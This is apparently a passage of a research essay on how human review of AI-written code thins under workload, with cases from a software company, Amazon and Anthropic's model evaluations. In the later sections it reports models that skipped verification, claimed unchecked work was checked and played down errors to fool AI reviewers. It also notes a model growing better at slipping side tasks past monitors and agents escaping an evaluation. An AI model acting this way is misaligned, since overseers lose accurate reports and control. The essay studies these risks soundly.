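
(1 − r) × d × L > c + g

At 95% accuracy, the left side is 20 minutes and the check takes 10, so the clerk stops checking once g exceeds 10 minutes. The penalty for overriding had to exceed 250 minutes before the clerk stopped checking, because the clerk incurs it only on the 4% of invoices where a check finds an error. People could therefore stop checking much more readily in an office where they feel slow or distrustful whenever they open a scan than in one where they must occasionally defend a disagreement.

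Biswas suggests testing the simulation by varying whether people see their colleagues check. A company could show some teams how often others check, then plant a few known errors to see whether those teams catch more than other teams do. The company would need the planted errors because a clerk who wants to look careful can open every scan without reading it.

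## Software companies with targets for AI use

A reviewer can read only a limited amount in a day, even if all their colleagues take checking seriously. Software developers are running into this limit because AI writes code much faster than people can read it.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the shared version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the unnamed company from January 2024 to April 2026.

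The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The announcement itself seems to have had little effect, because output grew mainly as each developer used AI more. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Because there were also more developers, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on about 39% of pull requests at first and 21% later, and approved without comment most of the others they reviewed.

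The table converts these shares into numbers, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | about 146 |
| None | 11 | about 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests, but the increase was far too small to keep up with the number submitted. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may still have read the code they approved silently, and half of all pull requests already received a silent approval before the surge. The AI reviewer may also have raised problems that a person would otherwise have mentioned. But the changes had become longer, so if people had read the extra ones as closely as before, comments would probably have increased more.

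Reviewers don't seem to have approved code more readily when an AI had written it. He et al. compared pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored with others by the same person in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the final decision. This suggests that reviewers were short of time rather than unusually trusting of AI.

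Careful reviews remained slower than before the surge. At the peak, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a human comment took more than about 114 hours from first commit to merge. In 2026 that threshold was still around 73 hours, compared with 63 before the surge. For all merged pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell, mainly because more changes skipped this kind of review.

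Some of that was ordinary automation, since the company chose to start sending changes through AI review and automatic approval. The growth in silent approvals looks more like context-induced automation. The company's target also gave reviewers little reason to slow down. Spending an hour on a colleague's code added nothing to the reviewer's own count of merged changes, and it delayed the colleague's merge.

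### What the revert rate can show

A revert undoes an earlier change, often because that change broke something. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, when it should have risen if reviewers had started to let through many more serious errors. The share of pull requests that developers eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. These figures are the best evidence that the company lost little by reviewing less.

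But the revert rate might barely rise even if the lost reviews had been useful. Suppose a review with comments catches half of all serious errors and any other review catches none. When 39% of changes get a review with comments, 80.5% of serious errors get through. When the share falls to 21%, 89.5% get through. Missed errors per change rise by only 11%, so a revert rate of 1% would become about 1.1%, which is easy to miss in monthly figures. But the company now merges nearly three times as many changes, so if AI-written code contains errors as often as the old code did, more than three times as many errors would reach the product.

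Developers also revert a change only after someone notices the problem and decides that undoing it is easier than repairing it. He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied each developer's bug fixes by 2.6 and total pull requests by 1.8. The extra fixes may repair old faults or new ones. Developers who submitted AI-labelled changes were more likely to open a fix in the same part of the code within a week. They may just have been busier, because they were also more likely to open a new feature there, by nearly the same margin.

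Other problems take longer to appear. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* found that developers rewrite or remove code by AI agents more over time than code by people. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work in which projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor sped up at first but accumulated technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder). Neither finding shows that reviewers missed errors, and rewriting code matters less if an AI can do it easily. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not suddenly collapse. The flat revert rate is good evidence for that claim, but weak evidence that the remaining review was sound.

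### Review in open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their code and review histories, so researchers can compare many of them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of pull requests by AI agents in popular projects. But maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody checked is probably lower.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no traces of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so who submits the code may matter more than whether an AI wrote it.

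*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects approved AI-assisted changes from contributors with little or no ownership of the code faster, and with less scrutiny, than changes from core members. This is harder to explain as a sensible saving of effort, because outsiders know the code less well, and a reviewer with limited time should usually check their changes more closely. The outsiders may have been making simpler changes.

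People don't seem careless when they do review AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers reported checking whether an AI's review comments were valid. Survey respondents may overstate their diligence, but both results fit the pattern at He and colleagues' company, where the main change was in how much code nobody examined closely.

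### How the expected speed rises

Expectations can rise without an email from the chief technology officer. Ranganathan and Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed staff two days a week and held about forty interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* They published early findings in the Harvard Business Review in February 2026.

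Employees who used AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, "often without being asked to do so". The researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), describe people running several AI agents at once, or writing code by hand while an AI produced another version. Scientific American reports that some of the extra work fell on engineers, who helped when colleagues had used AI to start building software they couldn't finish.

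The faster pace can then become normal, and people rely on AI more to keep up. This could leave them too little time for checking, as the example of the accounts office shows. Suppose an invoice takes 5 minutes to process and another 10 to check. In an eight-hour day, a clerk can handle 32 invoices with checks or 96 without. If half the clerks stop checking, the average rises to 64.

The manager makes 64 invoices a day the new target, which is no more than the average clerk already does. A careful clerk now has 160 minutes a day left for checks, enough for 16 invoices, or one in four. Once the careful clerks have adapted, the average is 80. If the manager makes that the target, they have time to check only eight invoices, or one in ten.

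The example of the invented clerks shows a possible mechanism. Ranganathan and Ye's findings, from one company, support the early part of it, in which people speed up of their own accord. But the findings are about pace and workload, not how many AI errors people accepted.

### More code than releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that releases grow much more slowly than code when developers use AI. Across three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, the cumulative effect was 180% on commits (saved changes to code), 50% on the number of projects and 30% on releases. If developers simply released whatever AI wrote, releases should grow about as fast as code. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total use did not.

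Their explanation is that people still do some of the steps between writing code and releasing it, and AI effort is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that AI and human effort are useful only in fixed proportions. A standard economic formula with equal weights shows what such a low figure implies:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

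A is AI effort and H is human effort, both starting at 1. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. But if A rises to 2.8 and H to 1.1, output rises by 36%. The equal weights are an assumption, so the exact percentages mean little, but with any similar weights the human steps soon limit output.

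Review is only one of those steps. Someone also has to decide what to build, test it and find users for it, so Demirer and colleagues' results don't show how much of the delay comes from review. A company can also relieve a bottleneck by doing less of the step that causes it. The company in He and colleagues' study partly did this when it let more changes through without a human review.

### Amazon's targets

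Amazon set its developers a target for AI use rather than output. It wanted 80% of them to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TelecomLive's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon employees admit to using AI unnecessarily* gives the target as more than 80% and adds that Amazon ranked employees on internal leaderboards by how many tokens they used, tokens being the units of text by which companies meter AI use.

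Amazon told employees that figures on their AI use would not affect their performance reviews. Fortune (2026) reported that several told the Financial Times they thought managers were watching anyway. Some gave AI agents unnecessary work to raise their scores. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough.

Targets for AI use probably cause waste more than they cause over-reliance. A developer who uses AI once a week to meet a target can easily check everything it writes, and one who runs pointless tasks to climb a leaderboard does not have to put the results into the product.

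At the end of May 2026 Amazon closed the leaderboard, saying it had achieved its purpose. The Miami Herald, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon replaced it with "normalized deployments", a measure that counts the AI-assisted code that ships. This is harder to inflate with pointless tasks. But if managers judge developers by it, developers have a stronger reason than they did under the leaderboard to get AI-assisted code through review quickly.

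### The outages of March 2026

Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026. In one, customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. Amazon attributed that outage to a faulty "software code deployment".

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who runs the systems behind Amazon's site, devoted a weekly meeting on 10 March to the outages. A briefing note seen by the Financial Times described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning widespread effects. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The Financial Times also reported that someone had removed a reference to generative AI from a document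 before the meeting.

Amazon's remedy was that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change, according to the Financial Times text in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

Amazon disputed most of this in a blog post. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the real cause was that its systems had let one user's error spread too far, and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI were false. It also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

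The briefing note and Amazon's reply conflict less about the incidents than they first appear to. A change that a person writes on an AI's advice is "AI-assisted" but contains no AI-written code. The note also covered several months, while Amazon's reply concerned the incidents of one week. The two accounts do contradict each other on the sign-off rule.

A broader safety measure may explain part of the confusion. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that Amazon had begun a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, which required engineers to get two reviews before deploying a change. This rule would apply to every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI, so Amazon could have introduced it without contradicting its denial.

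Even on Amazon's account, one engineer over-relied on AI, in the sense of accepting wrong advice. But that doesn't show that the engineer failed to check it, because the wiki page might have agreed with the AI. In the reviewer's inequality, d, the share of errors that a check catches, could have been close to zero for anyone who checked against that page.

Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* reports that an internal Amazon document traced some failures to safeguards that were missing or that people had bypassed, such as a rule that two people must authorise a change. This is the clearest sign of weak checking, but it has no particular connection with AI, and large websites also had outages before AI coding tools existed. Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* reports that Amazon told The Register it had seen no compelling evidence that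 incidents were more common with AI tools, but that it gave no data outsiders could check. The outages therefore don't show whether Amazon's engineers had stopped checking AI output.

### How much a senior engineer would have to read

Senior sign-off could still be a good idea for other companies if senior engineers have time to read the code. Figures from He and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much AI-authored code there is to review. In April 2026, the average developer at the company they studied opened 2.5 pull requests per active day, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored. That is about 2.25 AI-authored changes per developer per active day.

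The average change had about 288 lines, much more than the median of 61, because some changes are very long. If we assume a careful reader manages 400 lines an hour, reading one change takes 43 minutes on average. Another person would then need about 1.6 hours to read one developer's AI-authored changes for a day.

| Arrangement | Changes per senior engineer per day | Reading time per day |
|---|---|---|
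| 163 developers, 181 people to sign | 2.0 | 1.5 hours |
| 273 developers, 71 people to sign | 8.7 | 6.2 hours |
| Five developers per person signing | 11.3 | 8.1 hours |
| Ten developers per person signing | 22.5 | 16.2 hours |

The top two rows use the numbers of engineers at each level in He and colleagues' analysis. In the top row, everyone at senior level or above signs for the engineers below them, and reading takes an hour and a half a day, which is a lot but possible. In the next row, only the two highest grades sign, and reading takes up most of their day. The other rows show companies with fewer senior engineers, where reading would take a full working day or two. The estimates assume that junior developers produce as much as the average developer, and leave out the senior engineers' own changes, which somebody also has to review.

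A senior engineer with two hours a day to sign off the work of ten developers could give each change about five minutes. Reading a whole change in that time would mean reading 54 lines a minute, eight times the assumed speed, so the engineer would approve many changes after barely reading them. As in the law firm calculation, the developers might also check their own work less because a senior colleague was going to approve it.

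AI can make reading code faster. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 79% of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. But a senior engineer who reads only an AI's summary of AI-written code depends on that summary to reveal any errors. The study found no sign that using AI for review eliminated developers' difficulties with how much they had to review. Its interviews suggest that developers may turn to AI review because they already have too much to read.

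Sign-off is more practical when it covers only changes that could do serious damage. If one change in ten affects a critical system, a senior engineer with ten developers has to read about 2.25 changes a day, which takes 1.6 hours. Amazon's reported reset was similarly limited to certain systems. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output.

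## An AI developer that tests its model with the model's help

If an engineer approves faulty product code after barely reading it, a test or a customer may still reveal the fault. A fault in the tests is harder to notice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its AI model Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's testing before release, has a short section on this problem. Staff had used the model extensively, through the coding tool Claude Code, to debug the infrastructure for evaluating it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure".

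Anthropic warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand" or rely on a model for work that affects whether an evaluation can be trusted. That would be context-induced automation in the company's own safety testing, but Anthropic did not report that anyone had accepted such a change.

### From a test run to a release decision

Evaluation infrastructure is the software that runs the test questions. It starts the model in an isolated computer environment, gives it a task and some tools, stops it when time runs out, marks the result and adds up the scores. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Anthropic ran each task 15 times, with a time limit and a fixed share of computing power.

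Scores depend heavily on this software even when it works properly. Anthropic measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex at 57.5% on Terminal-Bench with one set of supporting software and 64.7% with another. In one test of AI research skills, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with experimental supporting software as with the standard kind.

A bug can shift a score just as far without anyone intending it. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 60% of a set of dangerous tasks. A new model solves 66%, but a hurried fix makes the testing software cut off one in eight successful runs just before they finish. The recorded score is about 58%, and the company releases the model without the safeguards. Staff would probably find a bug that raised the score sooner, because they would want to know why their release faced extra requirements, while a team in a hurry has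 less reason to question a low score.

This bug would be easy to find if somebody looked. About a fifth of the recorded failures would really be successes, so a person who read ten of them at random would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one success. Running an older model with a known score through the repaired software would also take little effort, but it would miss a time limit that affects only the new model because the new model works longer on each task.

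Anthropic's procedure had some protection against misleading scores. The company tested several versions of Opus 4.6 from different stages of training and used the highest score. This helps if one version has a bad run, but not if all the versions are tested with the same faulty software. A separate team also criticised the findings before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, made the decision. Reviewers can question a report's reasoning, but they would find a faulty time limit only by checking the runs or the code.

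Test scores could no longer settle whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The model had roughly reached the threshold below which Anthropic could easily have ruled this out, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey, in which none of 16 employees thought the model could do it. A bug that lowered the scores would therefore have mattered less here than in the invented example. But opinions are also hard to check, and Anthropic prepared a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that compliance with its policy would not depend on these opinions. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the release was correct but that the process behind it "is breaking down".

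### Sabotage and ordinary mistakes

Anthropic did not believe that using Opus 4.6 this way had created a significant risk. It thought models trained with its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

Both reasons concern sabotage, in which a model deliberately corrupts the tests, and neither covers ordinary mistakes. A model with no hidden goal can still misunderstand how a task is supposed to work and write a program that marks correct answers as wrong, and an engineer in a hurry can approve the program.

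The lack of evidence is also a little less reassuring because some of the tests that could have revealed hidden goals may have run on software that the model had helped to debug. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without automated monitors noticing. But some of Anthropic's evidence didn't depend on its own test software. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model separately, and Anthropic's staff had used it in their daily work before the release. Deliberate sabotage therefore seems unlikely, but the published reasons give little indication of how many accidental errors got through.

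### How much code there is to review

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure counts lines that the company can trace to Claude. The rest includes code that other programs generated, so people wrote less than 20%.

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

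Lines of code are a poor measure of productivity but a reasonable measure of how much there is to read. If reviewing code took an engineer one day a week in 2024, reviewing eight times as much with the same care would take eight days a week. Anthropic says it does not reward people for lines of code, so its engineers do not face the kind of output target described in the previous section. They still have far more code to review, and the company acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

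### When a model is the better reviewer

Anthropic has responded by having Claude review code too. In March 2026 it began selling a version of its internal review tool. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that customers say their developers are stretched thin and many changes get "skims rather than deep reads". The tool uses several AI agents to look for bugs in parallel, tries to filter out false alarms and ranks the rest by severity. A person still has to approve the change. Reviews average about 20 minutes and usually cost $15 to $25.

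At Anthropic, the share of proposed changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the tool. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. This suggests that false alarms are rare, although an engineer who accepted the findings without checking them would not mark any as incorrect. The figure also doesn't measure how many bugs the tool misses.

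The better evidence on missed bugs is from a retrospective analysis by Anthropic. The company found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. That would have been a substantial improvement, since the checks in place at the time had missed all of these bugs, but the other two thirds would still have reached the website. Anthropic does not say how many harmless changes the reviewer would also have flagged.

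A model is clearly the better choice when the alternative is a person who skims. Suppose one change in a hundred contains a bug that would cost the company $10,000, and automated review catches a third of these bugs. The review then saves an average of about $33 per change, more than the $20 it costs. The same $20 would buy 12 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. That time becomes more valuable as a deadline approaches, while the price of automated review stays the same. In one case that Anthropic describes, the tool flagged a one-line change that would have stopped a service from authenticating its users. Changes of that kind normally get quick approval, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem alone.

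The case for using a model as a reviewer is weaker when the reviewer has to know what somebody intended. An evaluation can run without errors and still measure the wrong ability. The person who designed it may see this at once, while an AI reviewer may find nothing wrong with the code. Automated review can also lead to automation bias, where people approve a change because the tool made no comments.

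### Errors that author and reviewer both miss

The claude.ai analysis is mostly evidence of how well Claude finds other people's mistakes, since Anthropic presents the result as Claude catching what its engineers had missed. Claude writes most of the company's new code, and it may be worse at finding errors in that code.

Suppose that a model reviewing human-written code catches 80% of one kind of error, which accounts for 60 of every 100 errors, and only 5% of the other 40. It finds 50 errors in total. Now suppose the model writes the code itself, makes the same mixture of errors, and removes the 50 it finds before submitting its work. Of the 50 that remain, 38 are of the kind it rarely catches. A second review by the same model finds about 12 of the 50, or 23%.

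| Reviewer | Errors found in human-written code | Errors found in the model's own code, after it has checked it once |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 50% | 23% |
| A person who finds 30% of errors of either kind | 30% | 30% |
| Both | 65% | 46% |

The model is equally skilled as a reviewer in the middle and last columns, but in the last column it also wrote the code and had already removed most of the errors it can see. A person who is much worse than the model at reviewing human-written code finds more of the remaining errors, because that person has different blind spots. With these figures, a company that replaced its human reviewers because of the middle column would be making a mistake once the model started writing the code. The size of the effect depends on how much the blind spots overlap, and the overlap here is invented.

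A reviewing model can also miss an error because the model that did the work gives a misleading account of it. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* describes tests by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which models skipped verification steps, reported the results as checked and played down errors convincingly enough to fool other AI systems reviewing the work. When Greenblatt asked one model whether it had noticed any issues, it immediately identified the critical flaw. Such a failure to report a problem is easier to remedy than a blind spot. A company can ask the model that did the work directly about problems, and have the reviewer judge the work without that model's summary. Greenblatt noted that his tasks were harder and more unusual than typical use, which probably made such failures more visible.

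Anthropic has tested for a related bias in its research on Claude's judgement. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's idea was better. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. A judge that favoured Claude would also produce a high figure when the researcher had chosen well, so Anthropic repeated the test on 127 such moments. The judge then preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

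This is good evidence against blanket favouritism, but it would not reveal mistakes that neither the judge nor the other models recognise. For code review, Anthropic could repeat its claude.ai analysis on bugs in Claude-written code that people found or that surfaced through failures in use. If Claude's review caught about a third of those too, shared blind spots would look like a minor problem.

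### What later system cards report

In February, Anthropic said it was monitoring the risk of relying on models under time pressure and developing mitigations. Two months later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed that the company had discovered oversights late in its evaluation process. These oversights had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do and of relying too heavily on its monitoring of their written reasoning. Anthropic added that it was not confident it had found all such problems.

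In the invented example of the time limit, the dangerous error is underestimating the model. But Anthropic did not attribute these oversights to deadlines or to code that Claude had written, so they don't confirm the February warning. They do show that errors can go undetected until late in the process at a company that is looking for them. Anthropic also wrote that its assessments depended increasingly on subjective judgement, because the model had reached the top of many objectively scored tests.

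Before allowing wide internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, its first such review. The review was meant to prevent the model from damaging internal systems, not to catch faulty evaluation code. According to IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only in later, monitored use, and that long-running tasks were hard to test thoroughly in 24 hours.

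Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports that the model was much less likely than any earlier one to leave flawed code unreported. If so, staff who rely on it should hear about more of its errors. But Anthropic also gives five examples of the model falling short of human researchers, and labels two of them "cheap verification skipped". An engineer who skips a check, assuming the model has probably done it, may be wrong.

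The same system card has a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". Rentier Digital's blog post *Mythos Won't Be Released. It's Already Deciding What Will* says that the reviewer was Mythos Preview, with access to the workplace messaging service Slack. A different model may have different blind spots, and it could use the messages to compare the published account with what staff had said. But two models from one developer probably have more in common with each other than with a human reviewer or another company's model.

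Anthropic also uses outside testers. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that tests by METR, an AI safety research organisation, had produced findings consistent with its own assessment. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it more uncertain. The change is therefore not evidence that hurried staff had approved bad evaluation code.

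### The normalisation of deviance

A team that approves one change it doesn't understand, and sees nothing go wrong, may find the next one easier to approve. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers are prone to this normalisation of deviance, in which a practice that violates safety norms gradually comes to seem normal because people repeat it and no disaster follows.

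The concept comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its seven astronauts. Engineers had openly documented erosion of seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each flight that returned safely made the next one easier to approve, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe.

Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of such drift. Pressure to produce makes safety work look like an obstacle. People take the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. The division of labour keeps warnings from reaching those who decide. Finally, overseers lose their independence, as when Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX's safety certification for the American aviation regulator. Barkett and colleagues see all four at AI companies, and consider the loss of independence perhaps the most advanced,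 because the developers write, run and enforce their own safety tests. A developer that also relies on the model to repair those tests has one less independent check.

This explanation differs from the accounts clerk's calculation. Barkett and colleagues contrast it with the idea that people consciously weigh the pros and cons of breaking a safety rule. The engineers who approved the *Challenger* launch sincerely believed it was safe. But a calculation can start the drift. An engineer may have a good reason to skip one check before a deadline, and after a year of uneventful releases the team may no longer think of the check as skipped. Relaxing the deadline would then not be enough to restore the check.

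A good record proves less when failures are rare. A clerk who has compared a thousand invoices with the originals has learned a lot about the software, because errors are common enough to show up. Suppose, though, that each of a developer's releases carries either a 1 in 50 or a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, and that both seem equally likely at first. Ten releases without a disaster would happen 82% of the time in the more dangerous case and 99% of the time in the safer one, so they should lower the probability of the dangerous case only from 50% to 45%. Newer models may also carry more risk than the ones that produced the record. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi similarly argues that the lack of a big disaster so far only modestly offsets the underlying rise in risk.

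Barkett and colleagues' argument is harder to apply to the Opus 4.6 evaluations, because deviance requires a norm and Anthropic's account mentions no rule against using a model to debug its own tests. Barkett and colleagues reply in general terms that in a new field with no mature standard, whatever the industry does becomes the standard. That may be true, but it makes their claim difficult to disprove. Anthropic's published warning is some evidence that its staff still noticed the practice, but it isn't conclusive, because NASA's engineers had also documented the eroded seals.

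Another weakness of the historical evidence is that all the main cases ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose these cases for their thorough records and say the cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. Many organisations under similar pressure may have corrected themselves or never had an accident. The paper also cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation and attacked the company Hugging Face. This shows that an evaluation can cause harm, but not that a gradual lowering of standards caused the incident.

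Barkett and colleagues admit that what they see at AI companies could also be a sign of organisations learning under difficult conditions. Under the test they propose, revisions to safety policies should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, but should follow competitive events and become more permissive if deviance is becoming normal. Anthropic's higher estimate of risk in September looks like learning by this test, since it followed safety incidents.

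A change to Anthropic's safety policy in spring 2026 is harder to classify because it loosened one part of a threshold and tightened another. The old threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" people make them. Anthropic had conceded that, read very literally, Mythos Preview and many other models already met this description. The new threshold requires AI that can replace scarce expert knowledge, so a model has to be more capable to reach it. But the new threshold also includes weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, while the old one required the potential to do far more. Anthropic calls the change a clarification and believes that its earlier models would fall below either version.
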